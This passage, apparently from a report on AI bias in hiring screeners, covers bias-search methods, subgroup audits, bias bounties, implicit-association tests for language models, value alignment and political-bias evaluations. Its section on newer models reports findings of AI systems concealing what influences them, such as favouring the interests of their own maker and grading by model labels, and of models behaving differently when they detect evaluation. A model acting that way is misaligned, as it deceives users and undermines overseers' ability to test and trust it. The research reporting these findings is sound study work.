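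All the biases about gender favoured women, and all those about race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment. The researchers suggest that post-training may have overcorrected for earlier biases, but they did not test this. Only six of the 52 biases concerned anything else (Spanish, good English and formal writing), so most of what the search found would have been on an ordinary list of biases to test. Some of the 52 also overlap, because the program tested gender in several ways, such as changing names or pronouns.

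To follow up the surprising Spanish result, Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the hiring test on four other models, using applicants fluent in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Fluency in Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity and not just to an extra language. This explanation is tentative because none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

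To check the method, the researchers also gave a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and missed the other six because its checker wrongly marked them as cited by the model. In five runs of the loan test on one model, the search found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice, so not finding a bias in a single run is not strong evidence that it is absent.

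The main limitation is that a language model still has to generate each concept. If it leaves out a concept that the screener's developers also overlooked, the search will miss the same bias they did. People can add their own concepts, and rejected applicants would be a good source of suggestions.

The search leaves out concepts that a model cites as reasons for its decisions, so it also misses some large effects. In hiring, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the search did not report this because the model cited it. An employer filling a job that needs little English would still want to know. Because "bias" here means only a systematic shift, someone still has to decide whether each factor is unfair.

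All seven models date from 2025, but newer models are also swayed by influences they don't disclose. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked newer models how likely the boom in AI investment was to collapse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of collapse when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different ones. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as the work of more capable models, and mostly did not say that the labels had affected the grades. A screener that sees the name of an applicant's university could make the same kind of mistake.

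A model may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise evaluations. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, telling models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias.

### Searching through subgroups

An auditor can also search a screener's past decisions for groups that it treats differently. Checking one trait at a time can miss a bias against a combination of traits, as in the earlier example of older men and younger women, but there are many combinations to check. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as being over 40 or having a career break, define 2¹⁰, or 1,024, full combinations. Including groups defined by only some of the traits, such as "women over 40", brings the total to about 59,000. With 10,000 applicants, each full combination would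 contain fewer than ten people on average.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the smallest group in which a result could show bias. The invented screener in the first section rejected 76 percent of applicants. If it rejected all ten members of a group, that would prove little, because this would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. If it rejected all members of a group of 11, the result would be just significant at the 5 percent level. An auditor who tested all 1,024 combinations with a Bonferroni correction would need a group of at least 37 in which everyone was rejected.

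In one subgroup auditing method, the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a 10-point gap in a group containing 2 percent of applicants counts as 0.2 points. One program, the auditor, searches for the group with the largest weighted gap. Another, the learner, adjusts the model to reduce that gap, and the two repeat the process. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that on real datasets this approach reduced unfairness to combined groups better than standard methods did. The weighting stops tiny groups from dominating the search, but it also lets a screener treat a tiny group very badly and still pass the audit.

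Kearns and colleagues defined groups by weighted sums of traits, which can be hard to interpret. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) argues for searching simple combinations of traits instead. A personnel director can act more easily on a finding about women over 60 than on one about people whose age, sex and postcode add up to more than some number.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) takes a different approach, counting only the part of a gap that sampling variation cannot explain. Suppose the screener shortlists 24 percent of all applicants but only one of the 25 in some group, or 4 percent. Chance could plausibly account for about 17 points of this 20-point gap, so only the remaining 3 would count. This keeps developers from retraining a model to fix gaps that are only noise. The method has so far been tested on at most a few hundred subgroups.

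Whatever the method, the worst group in a large search will look bad even if the screener is fair. If a screener shortlisted 24 percent of people at random from 1,000 groups of 50, most groups would have about 12 people shortlisted, but the worst group would typically have only three or four. An auditor should therefore search for the worst groups in one part of the data and check them in another part.

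### User reports and bounties

People outside a company sometimes notice a bias first. In 2020 many Twitter users complained that the program that cropped photographs for previews seemed to favour white faces. Twitter investigated and partly withdrew the program, then held a public competition in 2021 to find further harms. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) describes the competition as modelled on the rewards that companies pay for finding security flaws. Entrants had a week to examine the cropping model, and the winners shared $7,000. They found biases that the original complaints had not focused on. The top entry showed that the model favoured faces that looked younger and slimmer, as well as lighter-skinned, and another showed that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

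In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) found only five bias bounty programmes, all run by American organisations between 2021 and 2024. The US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding biases in a language model, and entrants didn't need to program. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* describes a four-day contest in which students and staff looked for prompts that brought out biases in popular AI tools.

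Competitions can also be combined with subgroup auditing. The survey describes a scheme by Globus-Harris and colleagues in which an entrant submits a group for which a model does badly and a better model for that group. If a program confirms the improvement on data the entrant has not seen, it adds the new model to the original. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated search did better than those who relied on algorithms alone. The scheme cannot repair a model whose data leave a group out, but it can show where a company needs more data.

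The rules of a contest affect what people look for. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from studying small groups such as transgender users. It also paid nothing to the users who had first raised the problem. Most of the five contests were open to the public, but the winners mostly had technical backgrounds. According to Kucenko and colleagues, Twitter was the only company that had run a contest on its own AI system. Companies may not want to pay strangers to find faults that they would then have to fix or explain.

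User reports worked well for photo cropping because anyone could upload two pictures and see the result. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with. An employer could let outsiders submit invented applications to a copy of its screener so they can compare the decisions. The employer can also use a complaint to design a paired test. If someone suspects that the screener rejected them because they spent a year caring for a parent, the employer can add the same year to 1,000 other applications and count how many decisions change.

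## What psychology, social science and design research add

The searches in the previous section can show that a screener treats two similar applications differently, but not how it came to do so or which differences matter to applicants. Psychologists mostly test whether a bias exists, fieldwork in companies can show how one arose, and design researchers ask people what they care about.

### From timed sorting to word vectors

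In the implicit association test, a person sorts words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings switch. Most people are faster in the first round, which suggests that they associate flowers with pleasant things. Versions of the test that use social groups find associations even in people who say they believe in equality.

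Psychologists disagree about what tests of implicit bias measure. Apsel and Jones (2026) note in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. An increasingly common explanation is that the tests measure which things a person has often encountered together, regardless of what that person believes.

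If so, a program that learns from text should pick up similar associations. In 2017 the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the test to word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

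To test whether men's names are closer than women's to words about careers, a researcher calculates for each name

*s* = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

The effect size is then

*d* = (average *s* for men's names − average *s* for women's names) / standard deviation of *s* across all the names

Suppose men's names have an average similarity of 0.40 to career words and 0.30 to family words, and women's names average 0.32 and 0.36. Then *s* is 0.10 for men's names and −0.04 for women's names. If the standard deviation is 0.08, *d* is 0.14/0.08, or 1.75, close to the maximum of 2.

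According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), vectors trained on large public text collections consistently reproduced biases known from the human test. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the vector test mixes explicit and implicit bias. An essay arguing that women belong at home and a novel in which every doctor happens to be a man can both shift the vectors, and the test cannot separate their effects.

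### Chat models that pass explicit tests

Developers of chat models often keep their vectors secret, and post-training can change what a model writes. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a test that needs only a model's answers, and applies it to eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

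GPT-4 did well on existing tests of explicit bias. When a question about two people gave too little information to answer, it chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. In the new test, the model gets a list of words in random order and has to write one of two names or groups after each. The score is the share of the first set of words that the model paired in the stereotyped way, plus the same share for the second set, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and random answers average 0. In one run, GPT-4 paired "boy" with five of seven sciences and "girl" with five of seven arts subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

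Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across the eight models. They warn against comparing these scores with people's, because the human test measures reaction times and theirs does not. "Implicit" here means only that the measurement is indirect.

### Whether associations predict decisions

An employer cares about these associations only if they affect whom a screener selects. Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task to match each stereotype. In one, GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on management and which one on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop.

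To link the word-association test to the decision test, the researchers had GPT-4 complete both in a single prompt, many times. With each additional point on the association score, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high. If the chance of such a decision were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be 73 percent at a score of 1. But GPT-4 made each decision just after writing out its associations, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The decisions also used the same stereotypes as the word lists, which the researchers acknowledge makes them less like real decisions.

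*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) separated the two tasks and got a different result. It tested eight newer models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Each model first divided 100 points among the kinds of school or university that a person with a given surname might have attended. It then scored 192 invented applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. The evidence about each applicant stayed the same when the surname changed.

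Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high-status schooling than common surnames, but the surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest clear effect, just under a tenth of a standard deviation, although its association was among the weakest. The correlation between association and decision across the models was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames, the correlation was only 0.07.

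The two studies also tested different kinds of decision. GPT-4 had to choose between two people with no good grounds for preferring either, so a stereotype could decide the choice. In the Chilean study, the models had four kinds of relevant evidence about the applicants and scored them instead of choosing between two. Bai and colleagues found much less bias when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. A screener may therefore be most likely to act on an association when it has to break a near-tie, so employers should include near-ties in their tests.

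Other studies also disagree about whether a model's associations predict its behaviour. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) had seven models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. The model that did best on artificial tests of gender and occupation was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased writer. But *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for a model's underlying biases and its behaviour on tasks, and found that biases could carry over. In *RPAM* (2026), Hodel, West and Caliskan compared a small chat model's ratings of how pleasant 399 words were with a measure based on the probabilities it assigned to words. The correlation was 0.73, though most of the words had nothing to do with social groups. Associations seem to predict behaviour best when the behaviour closely resembles the association test, and hiring does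 not closely resemble it.

### What experiments suggest about causes

Psychological experiments can also help identify where a bias comes from. Apsel and Jones gave the word association test, covering 15 stereotypes, to models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
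| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT figures come from two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something besides reasoning may explain part of that drop. The Claude figures come from one model with reasoning switched off and on.

Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, to check whether reasoning weakens every association a model has learned from text. For instance, "cause" often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "health". Reasoning did not reduce these associations. They suggest that reasoning instead helps some models apply values from post-training, which would cover racial stereotypes but not the word "cause". They could not test this directly because the companies do not publish enough about how they trained the models.

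Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training increased bias in word association tasks by making models less aware of race. A model that interprets "black" only as a colour is less likely to avoid pairing it with "horrible". Training the model to ignore race even more might therefore make the problem worse.

### Watching a team choose its target

Studying developers at work can show why they chose one target for a model over another, which experiments on the finished model cannot. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, draws on six months of fieldwork with a data science team at an American company. One of the company's businesses collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and sold these leads to dealers.

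Managers wanted better leads, but nobody had defined a good one. A natural definition was someone a dealer would finance, but the company had little information about what happened after it sold a lead, so the team turned to credit scores. It came to treat a score above 500 as the sign of a good lead. Someone with a score of 480 and a steady job would then count as a bad lead, even if a dealer would gladly have lent to them.

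Passi and Barocas found that the team kept renegotiating how to define the problem and rarely considered fairness explicitly. The available data and the company's business goals had more influence on the definition. An auditor who saw only the finished model could criticise the use of credit scores, but would not know which alternatives the team had considered or why it had dropped them. The study covers one company, so it cannot show how common this is.

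A newer study, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), covers more teams in less depth. Michael Madaio and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies about how they compare a system's performance across groups. The practitioners found it hard to choose measures, decide which groups to compare and get suitable data. Business pressures also led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. These are the practitioners' own accounts of their work, which may differ from what an observer would have seen.

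The company building the hiring screener could keep a similar record of its own decisions. If the team notes in its meeting minutes that it chose "still employed after a year" only because collecting work samples would have taken another three months, a later team with more time will know what to change.

### Value Sensitive Design

Value Sensitive Design is a method for considering people's values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, who wrote the 1996 classification of bias with Helen Nissenbaum, has developed it with others since the 1990s. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as a project develops.

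A conceptual investigation identifies the people a system affects and the values at stake, and considers how those values might conflict. It includes indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a technology without using it. Recruiters use the screener, so its indirect stakeholders include applicants and the people who would work alongside whoever gets the job. Privacy and fairness might conflict, because some applicants would rather not disclose their ethnicity, which the company needs for its bias tests.

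An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, observation and experiments to find out how people understand these values and what they do in practice. For example, applicants might care more about being told why they were rejected than about the exact cut-off. Recruiters might say that they read every application, while the software's records show that they rarely open any ranked below thirtieth.

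In a technical investigation, designers examine which values a design supports or hinders, or create features to support a chosen value. Ranking applicants by score helps recruiters work fast but makes them less likely to read carefully. The company could instead show everyone above the cut-off in random order, and let applicants correct facts that the software extracted wrongly from their résumés. It would then go back to recruiters and applicants to see whether the changes helped.

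The method goes further than testing for unequal error rates, since a screener with equal rates could still leave every rejected applicant without an explanation. Simon and colleagues complain that computer scientists often cite the method but adopt only parts of it, and tend to overlook people who do not use a system. They also accept that applying it properly takes a lot of time and several kinds of expert.

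A more basic problem is whose values count. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Alan Borning, who helped develop the method, and Michael Muller argued that the method claimed too much about universal values. They wanted its lists of values put in context, and they wanted publications to give participants' voices more room and identify the researchers' voices more clearly. The hiring company could interview 50 applicants and still decide by itself which of their concerns to act on. If the applicants wanted explanations and the legal department refused, the method would expose the conflict but not give the applicants a say in how it was resolved.

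### Letting affected people set the rules

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried giving people such a vote in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations that distribute it. Staff had to decide where each donation should go. Delivering to a nearby organisation saves volunteers time, but one further away may serve poorer people.

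Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build models of their own priorities. They compared pairs of possible recipients or set rules directly, then checked whether the resulting model matched their views. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for higher places.

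This can produce a compromise. Suppose five models rank three recipients, with two points for first place and one for second.

| Recipient | Ranks from two models | Ranks from two other models | Rank from the fifth model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 5 |
| Middle distance | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 6 |
| Far away, poorest area | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 4 |

The middle option wins although only one model ranked it first.

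Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs. In a simulation using past donations, the system sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the average drive longer. Building the models also helped staff notice inconsistencies in their own decisions.

The process left some questions about power open. Someone had to choose who took part and which facts about recipients the models could use, and participants gave the staff's models more weight than any other group's. The process would be harder to use in hiring, because applicants compete with each other and most have no lasting connection with the employer. A company could still ask past applicants and recruiters to compare pairs of anonymous applications, and see where the two groups disagree before setting the screener's target.

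### One word, several meanings

Researchers who study AI bias often leave "bias" undefined. In *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences on AI, language technology and fairness. They judged that 155 of the papers had no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 gave examples instead, and the other 94 only measured bias or defined it mathematically.

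Those 94 papers may be less vague than the count makes them seem. A formula that defines a set of pictures as biased when it shows unequal numbers of men and women does set a standard, but it leaves out why the numbers should be equal and who suffers if they are not.

The review also found that 151 of the papers studied gender, while 57 studied race or ethnicity and only a few studied subjects such as caste or stuttering. Researchers often explained that data with gender labels were easy to get. Most of the papers proposed a new test or a way to reduce bias, but only 20 explained how to apply their findings in a real system. The exact proportions depend on the search, which for two of the conferences covered only the first 250 results.

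Definitions matter more when people work together across fields. The table shows what four people from different fields might mean when they call the same screener biased.

| Speaker | Likely meaning | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Its predictions are too high or too low on average | Compare predictions with outcomes |
| Social psychologist | It associates a group with a stereotype | Give it a word association test |
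| Discrimination lawyer | It disadvantages a protected group without justification | Compare selection rates and examine the employer's reasons |
| Designer using Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition | It systematically and unfairly discriminates | Find out who loses, and on what grounds |

The first danger is that people mistake evidence about one meaning of "bias" for evidence about another. If a vendor cuts its model's association score from 0.5 to 0 and advertises an "unbiased" screener, a buyer may assume that it selects men and women equally, which the score does not measure. An association score can also miss other effects. In the Chilean experiment, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when given any surname than when given none, an effect that no test of stereotypes would have found.

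People can also try to remove a bias that does good. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that offers flu vaccinations first to older adults and young children. The model favours people by age, but these groups are at greater risk, so treating all ages alike would be unfair to them. *AI biases as asymmetries* uses "bias" even more broadly, to include patterns a language model needs in order to work, as the term "inductive bias" does.

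In *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) find that technical researchers often treat bias and discrimination as the same thing, or measure bias without asking whether anyone has suffered discrimination. In their example, an algorithm favours young applicants. This is discrimination only if the job does not justify the preference, as it would when casting a child in a film but not when hiring for an accounts department.

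A team can avoid most of this confusion by describing the finding instead of naming it. "Women score 0.2 lower than men with the same work sample" means the same thing to an engineer, a psychologist and a lawyer, and they can then discuss what to do.

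## Telling human biases from human values

A manager in a small town has hired only local people for ten years. The reason may be loyalty to a town with few jobs, prejudice against outsiders, or a false belief that outsiders soon leave. If a company trains a screening model on the manager's decisions, the records are the same in all three cases, and a model that accurately predicts those decisions will reject outsiders. But the company might want to keep the loyalty, while it should remove the prejudice and correct the false belief.

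The same problem arises whenever a system learns what people want by watching them. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Davey (2018) interviews Owain Evans, who has studied the problem. In Evans's example, somebody promises to clean the house but gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist. This may be weakness of will, or it may show that the person values living for the moment. Evans thinks telling biases from values is difficult and may be impossible in general.

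### Building known mistakes into the model

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use people's behavior to infer what they want. The methods represent a person's wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and search for the function that best explains the person's choices. They usually assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random errors. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns raters' choices into scores, makes the same assumption about choices between two answers.

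People's mistakes are often systematic. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A method that expects only random errors would conclude that this person wants to smoke. To solve this, they include specific kinds of mistakes in the model of how people choose.

One such mistake is inconsistency over time. In a common model called hyperbolic discounting, people divide the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures their impatience. If *k* is 1 and delays are in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so a person offered $100 now takes it. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the 30th day, they change their mind and take the $100.

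Evans and colleagues applied this to people walking to lunch. In the invented figures below, the walker passes a donut shop after three steps and reaches a vegetarian café after five.

| | Donut shop | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| Value without discounting | 10 | 18 |
| Value as it feels at the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 18/6 = 3 |
| Value as it feels at the donut shop's door | 10 | 18/3 = 6 |

A walker who doesn't foresee the change sets out for the café and ends up eating donuts, while one who does may take a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Either route would be odd for someone who simply prefers donuts.

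The program calculates how well many combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience explain the route. In one test, a walker chose donuts twice and the café once, taking the longer route to get there. The program gave a probability of 59 percent that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model that didn't allow for inconsistency over time gave donuts as the preference. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54 percent said the walker preferred the café. This is weak evidence that people reason as the program does, because a sample of 50 could easily give 54 percent if opinion were evenly divided. Better evidence comes from other participants, who explained a single route in their own words. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest.

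Researchers have since studied other departures from ideal choice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for what people attend to when they plan. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider a person who is still learning, whose early choices are a poor guide to what the person wants. They prove that some methods work under particular assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

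The company could test the manager in a similar way. If it gives the manager records showing that outsiders stay as long as locals, and the manager starts hiring outsiders, the cause was probably a false belief. To separate loyalty from prejudice, it could ask the manager to rate work samples labelled "local" or "outsider", with no job at stake. A manager acting out of loyalty would have little reason to mark down an outsider's work, so lower ratings would point to prejudice. Both tests assume that the manager responds sensibly to evidence and rates honestly.

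### Why behaviour fits opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why some assumption of this kind is necessary. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden parts, a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The planner turns the reward function into choices and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer has to work out both parts from the behaviour, *p*(*R*). At least three pairs of planner and reward function explain the manager's behaviour perfectly.

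| Planner | Reward for hiring a local | Reward for hiring an outsider | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Local |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Local |
| Indifferent: hires locals whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Local |

A system that tried to serve the manager would hire locals if it accepted the first pair and outsiders if it accepted the second. Under the third, it would have no reason to prefer either. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show how much harm the uncertainty could do. If the worst possible policy would leave somebody 100 points worse off than the best one, then any policy the system chose would be at least 50 points worse than the best under some reward function.

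Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
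2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. A few instructions also reverse both parts of any pair. The reversed version of the true pair is therefore about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than the pairs in the table, because it contains information that the behaviour does not.

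The first three steps follow if the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of a person's biases has to include how strong each one is. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and their answers can depend on their culture or on the order of the questions. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the third step makes it hard to use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposites.

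Two pairs that are "about as simple" may still differ enough for Occam's razor to strongly favor one. A common version of the razor halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a difference of ten bits would make one pair about 1,000 times as likely as the other. That would help only if the true pair were the shorter one. There might be almost no difference in a language where "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest". Somebody could also invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but they would need to know the true pair first.

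Another reply is that people judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable want or choice.

### Which assumptions would be enough

The modest assumption that people usually choose what they want in easy, familiar situations would rule out the strangest pairs, including those with the anti-rational planner. Somebody who orders coffee every morning, for example, probably likes coffee. But we still couldn't tell whether a manager was acting from loyalty or prejudice, because a rational manager could have either.

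Economists who estimate preferences from choices use a different kind of assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward function can be estimated exactly if, in every situation, some known way of acting has an expected reward of zero. In hiring, the analyst might assume that leaving a post vacant is worth zero. The analyst can then work out the values of the other options, but only with a model of how people choose, so the assumption would not expose a reversed planner.

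An observer might also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she stays in the game. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. Her choice is the same either way, but an observer who could see her reasoning would know whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence. The observer would still have to know what each step in the reasoning stands for, which is easier in a tidy program than in a brain.

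*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects to the whole approach for a different reason. A reward function reduces everything to one number, so it records that the manager prefers locals but loses the values behind the preference and how they relate to each other. The loss would matter as soon as circumstances changed. If the company opened an office in a city with plenty of jobs, loyalty to people who need work would no longer favour locals there, but a dislike of strangers might persist. The screener could not predict from a single number for "local" whether the manager would still prefer them.

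### Whether a system can be free of values

A developer might try to avoid these problems by building a screener that predicts only who will do the job well. Somebody would still have to decide how high a score should earn an interview. Let *m* be the cost of missing a suitable person, *w* the cost of interviewing an unsuitable one, and *q* the probability that an applicant is suitable. Rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of *q* × *m*, and an interview has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *w*. The interview is the better choice when

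*q* > *w*/(*w* + *m*)

| Judgement about the two errors | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Missing a suitable person is four times as bad | 0.2 |
| The two errors are equally bad | 0.5 |
| Interviewing an unsuitable person is four times as bad | 0.8 |

A team that sets the cut-off at 0.5 because it looks neutral has acted as if the errors were equally bad. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in 1953, pointing out that how much evidence people need before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

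1. Any imperfect system that sorts people will make errors of both kinds.
2. With the same data and model, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.
3. The data show how often each error happens but not how bad it is.
4. Whoever sets the balance between the errors therefore makes a value judgement.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. Similarly, a vendor could supply scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. This may be a good idea, because it moves one value judgement to someone better placed to make it. But the vendor has still chosen what to predict and which errors training should penalise most. Jeffrey's advice is even harder to apply to a language model, because it has to state some claims plainly, qualify others and leave many out.

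Some philosophers think that fairness in prediction depends only on accuracy, which would leave whoever uses the predictions to weigh the errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Eva holds that each group's average score should follow its base rate, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. The encyclopedia's objection is that fairness sometimes requires ignoring such differences, as when an airport screens every passenger's bags. Babic and Johnson King instead say that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, that ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and about 0.75 for white defendants. Using the same cut-off for both groups can produce such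 a difference when their base rates differ, so the ratio alone doesn't show that anybody cared less about Black defendants.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) argues more broadly that no technology used on a large scale is neutral, because any such technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. This is true of roads as well as screeners, so we can infer little from it about what a particular designer intended. The argument from errors is more useful in practice because we can use it to identify a specific choice that somebody made.

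Neither argument shows that every system is partisan. Nearly everyone agrees that missing a deadly infection is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. A hospital that sets its cut-off to reflect this has made a value judgement without taking a political side. A developer can therefore aim for political neutrality even if no system can be free of values.

### Two companies' tests of political bias

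OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason.

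For its older models, OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. It reports that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than earlier models. Angry liberal questions moved the answers most. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but that figure depends heavily on how often people discuss politics. If 1 percent of answers were political, for example, up to 1 percent of those could be biased.

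Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. A model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, effort and evidence.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
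| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The two tests apply different standards. OpenAI wrote ideal answers that follow its own rules and used them to develop its scoring, whereas Anthropic mainly compares a model's two answers with each other. A model that eagerly told both liberals and conservatives they were right could do well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for amplifying users' views. Anthropic's measure doesn't require anyone to write an ideal answer, but it works less well where the evidence favours one side, because two equally well-supported answers might then give a false impression of balance.

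Each company also used its own model as the main judge, although Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5. The two judges agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. Both judges could still be wrong, since models that learned from similar text may share a political lean. User perception is a third possible standard. Harrison (2025) reports research by Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which both Republicans and Democrats thought that language models leaned left on contentious subjects. This standard tests whether people will trust a system, but people can be wrong about whether an answer is biased.

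Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Both companies focused on American politics, and a position midway between the two main American parties might be well to one side of the debate in another country.

### The US government's rules

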